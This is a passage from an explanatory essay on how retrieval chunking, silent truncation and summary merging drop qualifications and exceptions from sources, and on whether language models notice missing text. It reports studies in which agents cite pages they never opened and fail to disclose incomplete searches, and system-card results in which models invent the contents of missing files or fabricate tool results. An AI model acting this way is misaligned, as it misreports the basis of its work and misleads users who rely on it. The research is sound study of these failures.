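For both models, the combination helped more than the two separate improvements added together. This makes sense if overstatement comes both from missing text and from the way models write. A model given the full document may still drop its qualifications. Instructions can make the model more careful with them, but only if it has read them. These instructions also worked better than the warning about inaccuracies that Peters and Chin-Yee tried, perhaps because they were more specific or because the models were newer.

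A model that can open the full source should therefore do so before summarizing it, and should keep the author's qualifications. If it has only items 1 to 5 and can't get the rest, it can still keep "subject to a valuation", but even a careful summary will leave out item 9.

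## What chunking and truncation remove before the model reads

A model can keep an author's qualification only if the qualification is in its input. In many products, software splits documents into chunks and selects some of them, or trims text that exceeds a length limit, so the qualification may be removed before the model reads the text.

### From document to answer

A retrieval pipeline starts work before anyone asks a question. It splits each document into chunks, often of a few hundred words or less. An embedding model, which is a program that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then processes each chunk, and the pipeline stores the results. When a question arrives, the same model embeds it, and the pipeline compares the question with the stored chunks, usually by cosine similarity:

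similarity(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

Here q is the list of numbers for the question and c is the list for a chunk. The closer the question and the chunk are in meaning, the closer the value should be to 1.

Embedding search can miss exact names and codes, so many pipelines also run a keyword search and combine the results. Another model, called a reranker, may then read each chunk alongside the question and reorder the chunks. The pipeline inserts the top few, often five, into the answering model's input.

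Suppose the charity with the unsold hall has a staff handbook that contains this paragraph:

> Employees may carry up to five days of unused annual leave into the next calendar year. Requests must reach the office manager by 30 November. None of this applies to anyone on a fixed-term contract, who loses whatever is left on 31 December.

If the pipeline cuts every 25 words, starting here, the first chunk ends at "November". The next chunk contains the exception and the first seven words of a paragraph about sick pay. When an employee asks, "How many days of leave can I carry over?", the first chunk matches the question closely. The chunk with the exception doesn't mention leave or carrying anything over, so passages about parental leave and booking holidays may well outrank it. If they do, the model receives the rule without the exception and answers, "Up to five days."

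That answer is faithful to the chunk but wrong for an employee on a fixed-term contract. The chunk ends with a full stop, so nothing in it suggests that an exception follows. Real chunks are longer than 25 words, but a pipeline that cuts by length will still separate some rules from their exceptions.

### Choosing better places to cut

The simplest precaution is *overlap*, which repeats the end of each chunk at the start of the next. If the overlap is v words, any passage of up to v words will appear whole in at least one chunk. Kreileder, Reisinger and Fischer (2026), in *Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts*, used 150-word chunks with a 15-word overlap. That is enough to keep a short sentence whole, but the handbook's rule and exception total 43 words, so a chunk boundary could still separate them.

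*Recursive chunking* cuts at paragraph breaks, or at sentence breaks if a paragraph is too long. *Semantic chunking* compares the embeddings of neighboring sentences and cuts where the similarity drops, which should be where the topic changes. With a generous length limit, either method would probably keep the handbook paragraph whole, but neither would help if the exception were in a different section.

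In tests, these methods have brought small gains or none. *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Śmigielski, Rajkowski and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on collections that included novels, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers. With fixed-size chunks, the top five results included a relevant chunk for 87.7% of questions, compared with 89.4% for a semantic method. A judge model scored the resulting answers 3.76 and 3.86 out of 5 on average. Fixed-size chunking took less than a second per collection, and the semantic method took about five minutes.

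LumberChunker, which asks a language model where to split the text, exceeded the 48-hour limit on seven of the eleven collections. Its average answer score of 4.35 was the highest in the study but came from only three collections. Fixed-size chunks averaged 4.33 on the same three.

Kreileder and colleagues found no benefit from grouping similar sentences in thirteen academic theses. This is weak evidence in the same direction, because they used small models and their automatic measure of faithfulness failed in 44% of cases.

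We can learn little about lost exceptions from these evaluations. When the exact text of the answer was marked in a collection, Śmigielski and colleagues counted a chunk as relevant if it overlapped that text. Retrieving the handbook's rule without its exception would count as a success by this measure.

### Adding context to a chunk

A pipeline can also leave the cut in place and add information about the text around the chunk. In *contextual retrieval*, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, a language model reads the whole document and writes a short note for each chunk. The pipeline places the note before the chunk and embeds the two together. For the handbook's second chunk, the note might read, "Exception to the rule on carrying over annual leave." The chunk would then match the employee's question.

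*Late chunking* reverses the usual order by running the embedding model on the entire document before cutting it into chunks. The numbers for each word therefore reflect the text around it, and the pipeline averages them within each chunk. The numbers for "None of this applies" would carry some trace of the leave rule, but the chunk's text would stay the same.

Only some of these methods give the answering model any new information:

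| Method | Effect on the search | What the answering model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Fewer sentences split in two | The chunk, with some words from the one before |
| Semantic chunking | Related sentences more often stay together | The chunk, with nothing about its origin |
| Late chunking | Chunks matched partly by their surroundings | The same text as with ordinary chunking |
| Contextual retrieval | Chunks matched by the note as well as the text | The note and the chunk, if the pipeline inserts both |

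*Reconstructing Context* (Merola and Singh, 2025) compared late chunking with contextual retrieval on medical documents. It used NDCG@5, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first five search results. Contextual retrieval, combined with keyword search and reranking, scored 0.317. Late chunking scored 0.309, and ordinary chunks with a plain search scored 0.303. The test had only 50 queries and about 300 documents, so differences this small could be chance. It also measured whether the search found the right document, not the right passage within it.

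Late chunking sometimes did serious harm, cutting the score with one embedding model from 0.246 to 0.070. Contextual retrieval was more consistent but used up to about 20 gigabytes of graphics memory, because the model that writes the notes has to read each chunk together with its document. Merola and Singh also gave the notes to the answering model and found no notable improvement in its answers. A small model wrote both the notes and the answers, and a stronger one might make better use of the notes.

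Stankovic (2026), in *Cross-Document Topic-Aligned Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that adding notes to semantic chunks made answers more faithful to the retrieved fragments. The share of claims that the retrieved text supported rose from 0.78 to 0.83 on questions that mostly drew on several Wikipedia articles, and from 0.74 to 0.80 on legal texts from the United Arab Emirates. The notes roughly doubled the time to prepare each document, to between 4 and 6 seconds, and cost $78 for 847 legal documents.

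One of Stankovic's legal questions was how long firms must keep financial records. A 2007 law set the period at six years, a federal decree made an exception for UAE nationals, and a 2019 amendment raised the general period to eight years. Given plain chunks, the model answered "six years, with some exceptions for UAE nationals." Given notes naming the law and year behind each chunk, it still answered six years but added, "This may have changed in 2019." The figure was still wrong, but the dates in the notes allowed the model to give the reader a reason to check it.

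Stankovic's own method correctly answered eight years, or ten for UAE nationals. It has language models collect passages on each topic from all the documents and combine them into a new text, which the pipeline then retrieves. Processing the same documents this way cost $420. The answering model also reads another model's account of the law instead of the law itself.

### Summaries made from summaries

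Developers take a similar risk when they summarize a long text in stages. In *hierarchical merging*, a model summarizes each chunk, then combines neighboring summaries into new ones, and repeats this until one remains. The model reads every chunk, but after the first stage it works only from summaries.

Suppose the summary of the first half of the board minutes drops "subject to a valuation", and the summary of the second half mentions a disappointing valuation but not the postponement. The merged summary will probably report a sale. The model merging them has no source text to check, so it treats the earlier mistake as fact.

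Ou and Lapata warn in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) that repeated merging can amplify a model's errors in this way. They tested whether source text would help, using Llama 3.1 models on 151 sets of US court documents and 194 recent books. In some versions, the model received sentences copied from the source along with the summaries it was merging, and in others the copied sentences replaced the summaries.

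They also checked, claim by claim, the summaries that the larger model wrote of one novel, Lucy Score's *Things We Hide from the Light*:

| What the model merged | Correct | Contradicted by the book | Not in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with source sentences | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| Summaries only | 59.1% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| Source sentences only | 48.8% | 23.3% | 27.9% |

Source sentences worked well as supporting evidence but badly as a replacement. On their own, they tended to cover one event or minor details such as casual dialogue, and left out much of the plot. Using the two together also scored better in automatic comparisons with expert summaries across both full collections.

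The evidence that merging itself amplifies errors is weaker. In a summary written in one pass from as much of the novel as fit in the model's input, 60.0% of claims were correct, almost the same as with plain merging. But 20.0% of its claims contradicted the book, compared with 27.3% for merging. Both comparisons use only one novel, so they are weak evidence.

The court documents averaged about 156,000 tokens, which would fit easily into today's largest context windows, so developers need merging less than they did. But research agents still pass summaries to one another. In the system that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines, the model that writes the final report works from a plan, one-page notes by other agents and a numbered list of web addresses. The instructions for human checkers include a warning that a sentence in the report might be based only on a page's title.

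### Truncation without a notice

Software can also remove text because it is too long. File readers and web fetchers often have length limits, and some of those described earlier add a notice when they cut text. Without a notice, the first 100 lines of a longer file look like a complete 100-line file, and a trimmed web page can end on a complete sentence.

Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured this loss in their own agent, which diagnoses computer faults from detailed records of a Linux system's activity. Over 720 runs, the surrounding software cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results (34%) before the model saw them, even though the longest input took up less than 6% of the model's context window.

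The software kept the beginning of each result and deleted everything past a fixed length. Among the results it shortened, a list near the end reached the model in only 4.7% of calls, while an earlier list reached it in 99.3%. In a test on data from a real system, the software kept 30 of the 118 records in the earlier list and none of the 128 in the later one, which contained the evidence of the fault.

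It is less certain whether this made the diagnoses worse, and Sehgal and colleagues regard that as an open question. In a controlled experiment, the agent named the faulty process in 15 of 15 runs with the cut and 14 of 15 without it, but it typically needed 68 tool calls with the cut and 53 without. The faulty process was so active that it also showed up in other data. On the real system's records, where the fault was much harder to spot, the agent succeeded in none of 5 runs with the cut and 3 of 6 without it. A model summarizing a document often can't recover a missing exception from the rest of the text, because the exception may appear only once.

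The cuts in this agent left a trace because each one broke the format of the data. Sehgal and colleagues also read the code of seven toolkits for building agents. One shortened tool output to its first 500 characters, and another deleted the middle of any output over 20,000 characters. Three did not cut tool output at all. Only one had a tool that cut at line breaks and added a notice of the cut.

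Partial text can also mislead models that grade other models. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes splitting very long transcripts for a grading model, which flagged one transcript as an incomplete submission. Anthropic believes the grader was confused because it had seen only part of the transcript.

### Citing pages seen only in part

Research agents often cite pages they have never opened, although a citation usually suggests that the writer has read the source. Search tools make this easy by returning page text along with the links. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), each search gave the agent up to 10,000 characters from each of five pages. Its answers typically contained 29 citations to six different documents, and the answers could not have drawn on any text past the limit on those pages.

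*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested how much the length of the extract matters. A small model that runs on a laptop wrote short research reports on 63 topics, and an automatic checker judged whether each cited paper supported the claim attached to it. When the model received 400 characters of each paper, the papers supported 45% of its cited claims. The share rose to 55% at 800 characters and 58% at 1,500. A larger model might gain less from longer extracts, and some of the remaining errors surely come from the model's writing rather than missing text.

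Chaganti also cites an earlier study in which replacing well-chosen snippets with full pages made citations worse, because the extra text made it harder to match claims to sources. Giving an agent more pages can also cause problems. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated research reports by 14 models. Their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest point and fell as the agents searched more. Developers may therefore get better results by showing an agent more of each page rather than more pages.

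*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) treats an address as fabricated if the agent cites it but never visited it, even when a snippet supports the claim. This strict rule makes sense if readers take a citation to mean that the agent read the page.

Agents can also give answers about whole collections after reading very little of them. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) asked agents to find every document that met a condition, such as every claim contradicted by its accompanying passage. In one run, GPT-6.1 Sol searched 290,956 documents using rules it wrote after looking at samples. About 99% of the documents never appeared in its input, but it still found 2,057 correct answers, including 1,523 documents whose text it had never been shown.

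Writing rules is a sensible way to search a collection that large, but the user needs to know that the agent did not read most of it. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra found on average 63% and 70% of the documents they were looking for, but in 184 of their 200 combined runs, the final message did not acknowledge that the search was incomplete. Claude Opus 5.5 found 82% and said in 72 of 100 runs that its results might be incomplete. It usually divided the documents among helper agents, although on some tasks the helpers saw only excerpts.

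### What a pipeline can pass on

Most of the information needed for an accurate scope label exists before the cut. When software splits or trims a document, it can record the title, the total length, the position of the piece and whether text follows. It doesn't need a language model to do this. The handbook's first chunk could arrive with this line above it:

> Staff handbook, section 4.2, words 1,201 to 1,225 of 9,400. Text continues. Full section: handbook.pdf, page 12.

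The model can use the total length and position to state exactly how much it saw. The words "Text continues" mark the cut and may help the model notice that something is missing. An agent can use the file name and page number to find the rest.

A notice can be more useful if it explains how to get the missing text. *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) describes a system that saves every long output in full. The model sees the beginning and the end, separated by a notice that gives the total size and the location of the complete file. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) adapts its advice to the available tools, so it never tells an agent to use one it doesn't have.

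Some evidence suggests that a cut-off marker works better when it includes advice, such as how to narrow the search. *TurnCost* (2026) examined records of coding agents and found 518 cut-off markers. The agent's next action was a narrower request 76.9% of the time after a marker with advice, compared with 44.0% after a bare marker. Only 50 of the markers were bare, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The records also don't show whether the agents recovered the text they needed.

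A link to the rest is still a poor substitute for the text. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, some agents received long output directly, cut to a fixed length, while others had to use an outline to find what they needed in a saved file. The two groups computed the correct value about equally often, but the agents using the outline gave it as their answer less often. When a rule's exception is only a sentence away, as in the handbook, the pipeline should also insert the neighboring chunk.

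## Whether models notice that something is missing

Many pipelines give the model a fragment without any neighboring chunk or a notice that text was cut. Only the fragment itself, the user's request, or the model's memory of the source can then show that text is missing.

### Signs of a cut

Careful writers mark their cuts, often with an ellipsis. A bracketed capital, as in "[T]he board will sell the hall", shows that an editor replaced a lowercase letter, so the original sentence began earlier. The missing words may be harmless, such as "As the treasurer proposed", or they may make the sale conditional, such as "Unless the valuation disappoints".

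Other signs are accidental, and all of them can mislead:

| Cue | What it suggests | Why it may be wrong or unimportant |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsis | Someone left words out | Writers also use it for a pause |
| Bracketed capital | The quotation starts partway through a sentence | The missing words may be trivial |
| Text that ends in mid-sentence | Something cut the text | The author may have left a draft unfinished |
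| "See the exceptions in section 7", with no section 7 | The source has other parts | Section 7 may belong to another document |
| "Page 3 of 12" | Most of the source is missing | The other pages may be appendices |
| The model's memory of the source | What the missing text says | The model may misremember it |

A model's memory of the source is the only cue here that can supply the missing text, but it is least reliable for famous lines quoted out of context, where it would help most. People who quote such a line rarely include the rest of the paragraph, so the model's training text may contain the line far more often than the author's reply to it.

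The other cues mostly show that something is missing, but not whether it matters. A model can add a scope label from these cues alone, but for a distortion warning it needs a clue in the wording, such as "subject to a valuation" in the board minutes. The first chunk of the staff handbook has no cue of either kind.

### Finding deleted lines

In early 2025, language models often failed to identify missing text even when they had the complete original to compare with. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asked them to list exactly the deleted lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program can solve the task.

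The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2 out of 100. No model scored above 40 on the code. Models found added lines much more easily than deleted ones. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems, the three models they tested scored about 99.5, compared with between 30 and 74 when lines were deleted from the poems.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in *attention*, the mechanism by which these models draw on other parts of a text as they process each word. An added line gives the model something to attend to, but a deleted line leaves nothing in the copy. To test this, they put a marker with the words "missing line" at each gap:

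| Model | Poems | Poems with marker | Code | Code with marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 87.4 | 35.7 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.2 | 50.4 | 31.3 | 46.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 60.7 | 29.0 | 46.8 |

Across all three kinds of document, the marker raised average scores by 41.9% relative to the scores without it. This fits the attention explanation but doesn't establish it, because the marker also makes the task easier. A model that is shown where each gap is only has to look up the missing line. Either way, the result is useful to people who build pipelines. A row of ten underscores also helped, but less than words did, so a notice that describes the cut in words may work better than a symbol.

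Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues think this is because scattered single deletions keep interrupting a model as it reproduces the text, while deleting more lines creates longer runs of missing lines. This is discouraging for summaries because a single missing sentence can reverse the meaning.

These scores are a poor guide to current models, which are much stronger and can often run a program to compare two files. A more basic problem is that the test lets models compare the text with the original, which a model summarizing a fragment can't do. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their test may therefore overestimate how well models do in realistic situations, and say that even solving it would not prove that a model handles omissions well.

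### Whether the text can answer the question

A user's question can reveal a gap that the text alone does not. If someone asks when the hall will be sold and the fragment gives no date, the model can detect that the answer is missing even if it finds no sign of a cut.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a definition. A question and the text supplied with it have *sufficient context* if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the text. That answer doesn't have to be true, so a checker can apply the test without knowing the right answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

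The researchers built an automatic rater by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example. The rater agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. They then used it to sort questions from three collections and examined how four models answered them.

When the context was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Retrieved text also made them less likely to abstain. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question when it had no supporting text, but on only 18.6% when it had some. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text may make a model more confident.

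Yet the models answered correctly in 35 to 62% of cases with insufficient context. Some of those answers came from training, some from combining partial evidence with knowledge from training, and some from lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. A product that refused whenever the rater rated the context insufficient would lose these correct answers. Combining the rating with the model's confidence worked better, and it led to a 2 to 10% increase in the share of the model's answers that were correct.

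Joren and colleagues studied question answering and list summarization among the things they did not analyze. They give the example of a request to summarize reviews of five-star hotels in Mallorca, where the text might contain no reviews, or reviews of other hotels. Almost any fragment would count as sufficient for "Summarize this", because unlike the hotel request, it doesn't specify what the text should contain.

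The definition also misses text that seems to answer the question but later turns out to be wrong. Given only the first chunk of the handbook, "Up to five days" is a plausible answer to the employee's question about leave, so a rater would probably pass it. A rater would probably also pass items 1 to 5 as enough to answer what the board decided about the hall. A sufficiency check can catch a missing answer, but it is unlikely to detect that an excerpt omits an exception to the answer it gives.

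### Asking what is missing

A model may also judge the same text sufficient in one run and insufficient in another. *Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) describes a passage that reports Metallica's 2004 earnings as $43.1 million, thanks to a tour. When asked whether the passage was enough to tell how much the band earned from the tour, the model answered yes in one run and no in another, because the figure might include other income.

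Their method, published in December 2025, asks the model to name the missing information and then checks the answer:

1. A small model reads the question and the text five times, and each time writes down what information is missing.
2. Software turns the five statements into embeddings, h₁ to h₅, and chooses the statement most like the others. This is the one with the highest average cosine similarity, (1/4) Σ similarity(hᵢ, hⱼ), summed over the other four.
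3. A stronger model, GPT-4o, looks for that information in the text. If GPT-4o finds it, the method labels the text sufficient, and otherwise insufficient.

The last step matters because a model can report a gap that doesn't exist. Jain and Garimella compared their method with the rater from *Sufficient Context*, which they ran on GPT-4o, and theirs was more accurate on nine of eleven datasets. The gain was about one percentage point on HotpotQA, where most questions ask for specific facts, and 15 points on a set of more open-ended questions about BBC articles.

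On the other two datasets, their method did much worse. It scored 57.6% on FaithEval, compared with 78.1% for the rater, because FaithEval requires an explicit answer and the method allowed reasonable inferences. For a question about what teachers are at high risk for, the benchmark's makers had deleted the sentence about burnout, but the text still listed stress among teachers' occupational hazards, and the method accepted stress as the answer. After Jain and Garimella told the checking model to reject inferences, accuracy on FaithEval rose to 90.2%. They chose this change after studying errors on the same benchmark, so it might help less on new data.

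How strict the check should be depends on the user. Someone who wants the gist of the passage can accept stress as an answer, but a lawyer who needs the exact terms of a contract can't accept an inference. The method's other advantage is that it describes what is missing. A model given items 1 to 5 of the minutes and asked whether the sale is going ahead might reply that the valuation result is missing. It could then search for the valuation or tell the user about the gap.

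### Questions the material only partly covers

A fragment often answers only part of what a user wants to know. Mohammadi (2026) tested this in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a small pilot published in November, using three-part questions. In one, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires and whether an average of 70% is enough. The reference material covered one, two or all three parts.

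There were five such questions, each with six versions of the material, making 30 cases. Two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, answered each case five times. Some versions could easily lead to a wrong inference. For example, one included the rules that visa holders must pay a health surcharge and that their family members have the same entitlement to healthcare, but omitted what the surcharge pays for. A reader could wrongly conclude that paying it makes healthcare free for the whole family.

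A judge model graded the answer to each part of the question separately. If the material did not cover a part, the judge counted any factual claim about it as unsupported, even if the claim was true or hedged. Mohammadi then repeated the test with one more sentence in the instructions, telling the model to answer only from the material and to say so when the material did not cover part of the question.

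| Share of parts | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, with instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered, with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered, with an unsupported claim added | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered, but left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

The models could mostly tell which parts the material covered, since adding one sentence to the instructions would not otherwise have had such a large effect. Without that sentence, they answered the other parts anyway. This didn't violate the original instructions, which only called the model an advisory assistant and gave it the material. The added sentence had a small drawback for Llama, which began to withhold some answers that the material did contain.

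The grading counted silence about an uncovered part as correct, the same as saying that the material did not cover it. The 0% therefore shows that Haiku stopped making claims about the uncovered parts, but not how often it told the user they were missing.

With the instruction in place, most of the remaining errors overstated the source material. The models turned the statement that many job sites prohibit bots into an unqualified "No", and "Most programmes require 6.5" into a statement that the required score was 6.5. Peters and Chin-Yee found the same tendency in summaries of medical research. Here it persisted even though the instruction almost stopped the models from inventing answers.

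These errors are hard to count. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models tested, was also the judge for the table. Mohammadi then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade the same answers. For answers given with the instruction, this raised the share of covered parts with an added claim from 2% to 17% for Haiku and from 8% to 19% for Llama. The rates for uncovered parts changed less, to 2% for Haiku and 9% for Llama.

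The choice of judge also affected which model looked better. Without the instruction, the Haiku judge put Haiku 10 percentage points ahead of Llama in the share of parts handled correctly. The Sonnet judge put Haiku 2 points behind, too small a difference to show which model was better. Haiku may have favored its own answers, but it was also a more lenient judge in general, and the data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

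Mohammadi also labeled samples by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts. In the last round, the Haiku judge agreed with these labels on 20 of 30 parts and the Sonnet judge on 22. Most disagreements were over whether an answer had added to or strengthened the material. RAGAS faithfulness, a standard automatic measure, calculates the share of a response's statements that the supplied text supports. It was unsuitable because it counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported. In one check, it gave all twenty responses less than full marks, including five that Mohammadi considered free of unsupported claims.

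The pilot is too small to give reliable rates for AI models in general. One person wrote the cases, the grading rules and the hand labels, and both judges come from the same company. The drop in unsupported claims is probably too large to be due to chance, but Haiku scored nearly perfectly with the instruction, so these cases are too easy to distinguish between stronger models.

### Missing attachments

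The easiest gap to notice should be an entirely missing document. Anthropic tests for this and reports the results in some of its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. One set of 500 prompts refers to things the model has not received. A prompt may mention a missing attachment, contain a template with an unfilled slot, or refer to an earlier conversation that never took place. The model passes if it asks for what is missing instead of inventing it.

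Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) gives the share of prompts on which each model avoided inventing anything. Claude Mythos Preview scored 94%, Claude Opus 4.7 92% and Claude Opus 4.8 91%. Mythos 5 scored 82%, though it is more capable than all three.

Anthropic links the drop to Mythos 5's general tendency to attempt an answer rather than decline. The same tendency helped on factual questions, where the model gave more correct answers than its predecessors. So training a model to answer more questions may also make it more likely to invent the contents of a missing file.

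A second set of 500 prompts asks the model to use a tool it doesn't have, for instance to read a file or run a command. Mythos 5 scored 87% on these, behind Opus 4.8 at 95%. In the earlier card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic notes that older models often made up tool results as if a program had run. A model that does this when a user asks for a summary of a file could invent the file's contents and summarize those.

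Anthropic selected prompts on which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, tended to hallucinate, so these percentages do not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. They are also weak evidence of how models handle fragments. A prompt that mentions an absent attachment identifies what is missing and leaves the model nothing to summarize. But a model given items 1 to 5 of the minutes has enough text to write a fluent summary, and the request may not mention items 6 to 11.

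Anthropic lists no separate missing-context test in the contents of two later cards, the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). According to the September card's summary, Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs. That finding comes from a broad audit in which one AI model probes another in simulated scenarios and a third scores the result, so it can't be compared directly with the 82% that Mythos 5 scored on the missing-reference prompts.

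## When a model should say that it has seen only part of a source

A model that notices a gap still has to decide whether to mention it. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Anyone who presents a summary as an account of a source implies that it reflects the whole source.
2. A model that has only a fragment lacks the evidence for that.
3. Honesty includes preventing a false belief that one's own words would create, if this costs little.

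If all of these conditions hold, the model should tell the reader that it has seen only part of the source. Each condition has exceptions, which affect when the model should say this and how much it should claim.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in the 1970s how people convey more than they state. Listeners assume that a cooperative speaker gives as much information as the conversation needs, so a user who reads only that the charity's board approved the sale will infer that the approval still stands. Grice called such an inference an *implicature*. A speaker can cancel one by adding a few words, such as "at least in the first five items".

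A model should consider what the user knows about its input, which may differ from what they know about the document. Someone who pasted in items 1 to 5 and has the other six at hand won't be misled by an unlabeled summary, so a label adds nothing. But someone who uploads a forty-page report may not know that the software passed only twenty pages to the model. OpenAI (2025) acknowledges a similar problem in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. ChatGPT truncates very long conversations, and the user "may not be aware of this truncation".

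The user's question usually determines how much of a source matters. This answers another objection, that every summary would need a notice because every text is part of something larger. The minutes belong to years of minutes, and Darwin's chapter belongs to a book, which belongs to a long scientific debate. But a user who asks "What does chapter VI argue?" is asking only about the chapter. "What did Darwin think about the eye?" requires at least the rest of the paragraph, and a thorough answer would also use Darwin's letters. The boundary can be vague, but a person who asks what the board decided clearly means the whole meeting.

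The claim that the model lacks evidence is also too strong, because the model can use its knowledge of a type of document to judge how well a fragment represents the whole. For some types, a fragment represents the whole quite well. A paper's abstract usually gives its main finding, and the second page of a recipe is unlikely to contradict the first.

Telling users that a model has seen only part of a source also has drawbacks. A one-sentence notice takes a couple of seconds to read, but someone who reads fifty summaries a day may start to overlook these notices. A warning can also be unfair to a third person. If a model tells a user that a clip may be misleading, the user may suspect the friend who sent it, even if the clip is a fair sample of the speech.

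Silence can be dishonest here even though the model did not cut the text and can't conceal an item 9 it has never read. The model knows that it has read only part of the minutes. A bystander who overhears a misunderstanding may have little duty to correct it, but the model has a stronger duty because its own summary would cause the false belief.

### Why a warning needs more evidence than a label

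Despite these objections, a model should state which part of a source it saw when the question covers more than that fragment and the user may not know what the model received. This scope label is true whatever the missing text contains, and the model can give it without accusing anyone.

To justify a distortion warning, the model still needs a specific clue, such as the words "subject to a valuation", because the absence of items 6 to 11 doesn't make them likely to change anything.

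When the model has such a clue, it should mention it. If it writes only, "This covers items 1 to 5," it leaves out its best reason to doubt that the sale will happen.

### Four policies

A developer could make the model *always give a scope label* when it knows that it has a fragment. This policy requires no guesses about unseen text, so the model can follow it consistently and a tester can easily check it. Readers can also learn that a missing label means the model found no sign of a cut, which they couldn't infer if the model labeled only some of the fragments it recognized. The drawback is clutter, since a student who wants Darwin's sentence in plainer English would get a label too.

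Under a more selective policy, the model would *warn only of likely material omissions*, meaning those that might change what the reader believes. Because its warnings would be rare, people would have more reason to read them. But the policy depends on the model's judgment about what is missing. Given the first chunk of the staff handbook, which has no hint of the exception, the model would give no warning, and an employee who is used to its warnings might assume that nothing important is missing.

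*Staying silent unless asked* has some advantages. People often paste in text to translate it, shorten it or correct its grammar, which doesn't involve the rest of the source. They chose the passage and can ask about its limits if they care. Some summaries also go straight into other software, where an unexpected sentence can cause an error. The policy works well when the user cut the source but badly when software did, because users won't ask about a cut they don't know about.

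Finally, the model could *look for the rest first*. Only this policy can resolve the uncertainty. For example, the model may find item 9 and report that the board put off the sale. But the search takes time and money, and the full source may be private, behind a paywall or lost. The model may also find a different version of the document. If the search fails, the model still needs one of the other policies.

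A model can combine these policies. It can look for the missing text when this takes little effort and the user would not object, label its answer as based on part of the source if it still has only part of what the question is about, and add a warning if it has a specific reason to.

### An illustrative rule for warnings

A little arithmetic shows how likely an omission must be before a warning makes sense. Let p be the chance that the missing text contains a material omission, and L the harm if the reader is misled. Let r be the share of that harm a warning would avert, and c the cost of giving one. Without a warning, the expected harm is p × L. With one, it is p × (1 − r) × L, plus the cost c. The warning is therefore worthwhile when

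p × r × L > c

This is only an illustration. Nobody has measured these quantities for ordinary fragments, and the numbers below are invented.

Suppose that r = 0.5, L = 100 and c = 1. The model should warn the reader if p = 0.05, because p × r × L is then 2.5, which is more than c, but not if p = 0.01, which makes the product 0.5. The break-even value of p is c / (r × L), or 2%. It falls as the stakes rise, so if L were 1,000, as it might be for a contract, the break-even value would be 0.2%.

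The rule can recommend a warning even when the excerpt is probably fair. If a model gives many warnings at p = 0.05, about nineteen out of twenty will concern excerpts that omit nothing material. These warnings do little harm if they only take a moment's attention, but they do much more if each one casts doubt on someone. To account for that harm, let a be the burden on the reader's attention and s the harm of unfair suspicion, which arises only when there is no material omission. Then c = a + (1 − p) × s.

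The table keeps L at 100. It assigns the scope label a smaller benefit than the warning because a label gives the reader no reason for doubt. It also assigns the label a much smaller drawback.

| Statement | r | c | Worth giving when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope label | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Distortion warning that casts doubt on nobody | 0.5 | 1 | 2% |
| Distortion warning that casts doubt on the person who shared the text | 0.5 | 1 + 4(1 − p) | 9.3% |

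With these numbers, a 1% chance of a material omission justifies a label but not a warning, and a 5% chance justifies a warning only if it won't make an innocent person look dishonest. A model that has already given the label should count only the extra harm that a warning would avert. If the label alone averts 20% of the harm and the two together avert 50%, the warning adds 30%, and the break-even point for a warning that doesn't cast doubt on anyone rises from a 2% chance of a material omission to 3.3%.

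r also depends on the policy. If a model warns about everything, readers will probably ignore its warnings, so r falls even for the ones that matter. The same rule applies to looking for the missing text. When the search succeeds, r is close to 1, and c is the time and money it took. Opening the next page of a file takes so little of either that the model should nearly always do it.

The rule's weak point is p, which the model has to estimate from the fragment, the kind of document and how the text arrived. A badly calibrated model will warn at the wrong times however good the rule is.

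### Standards in law and journalism

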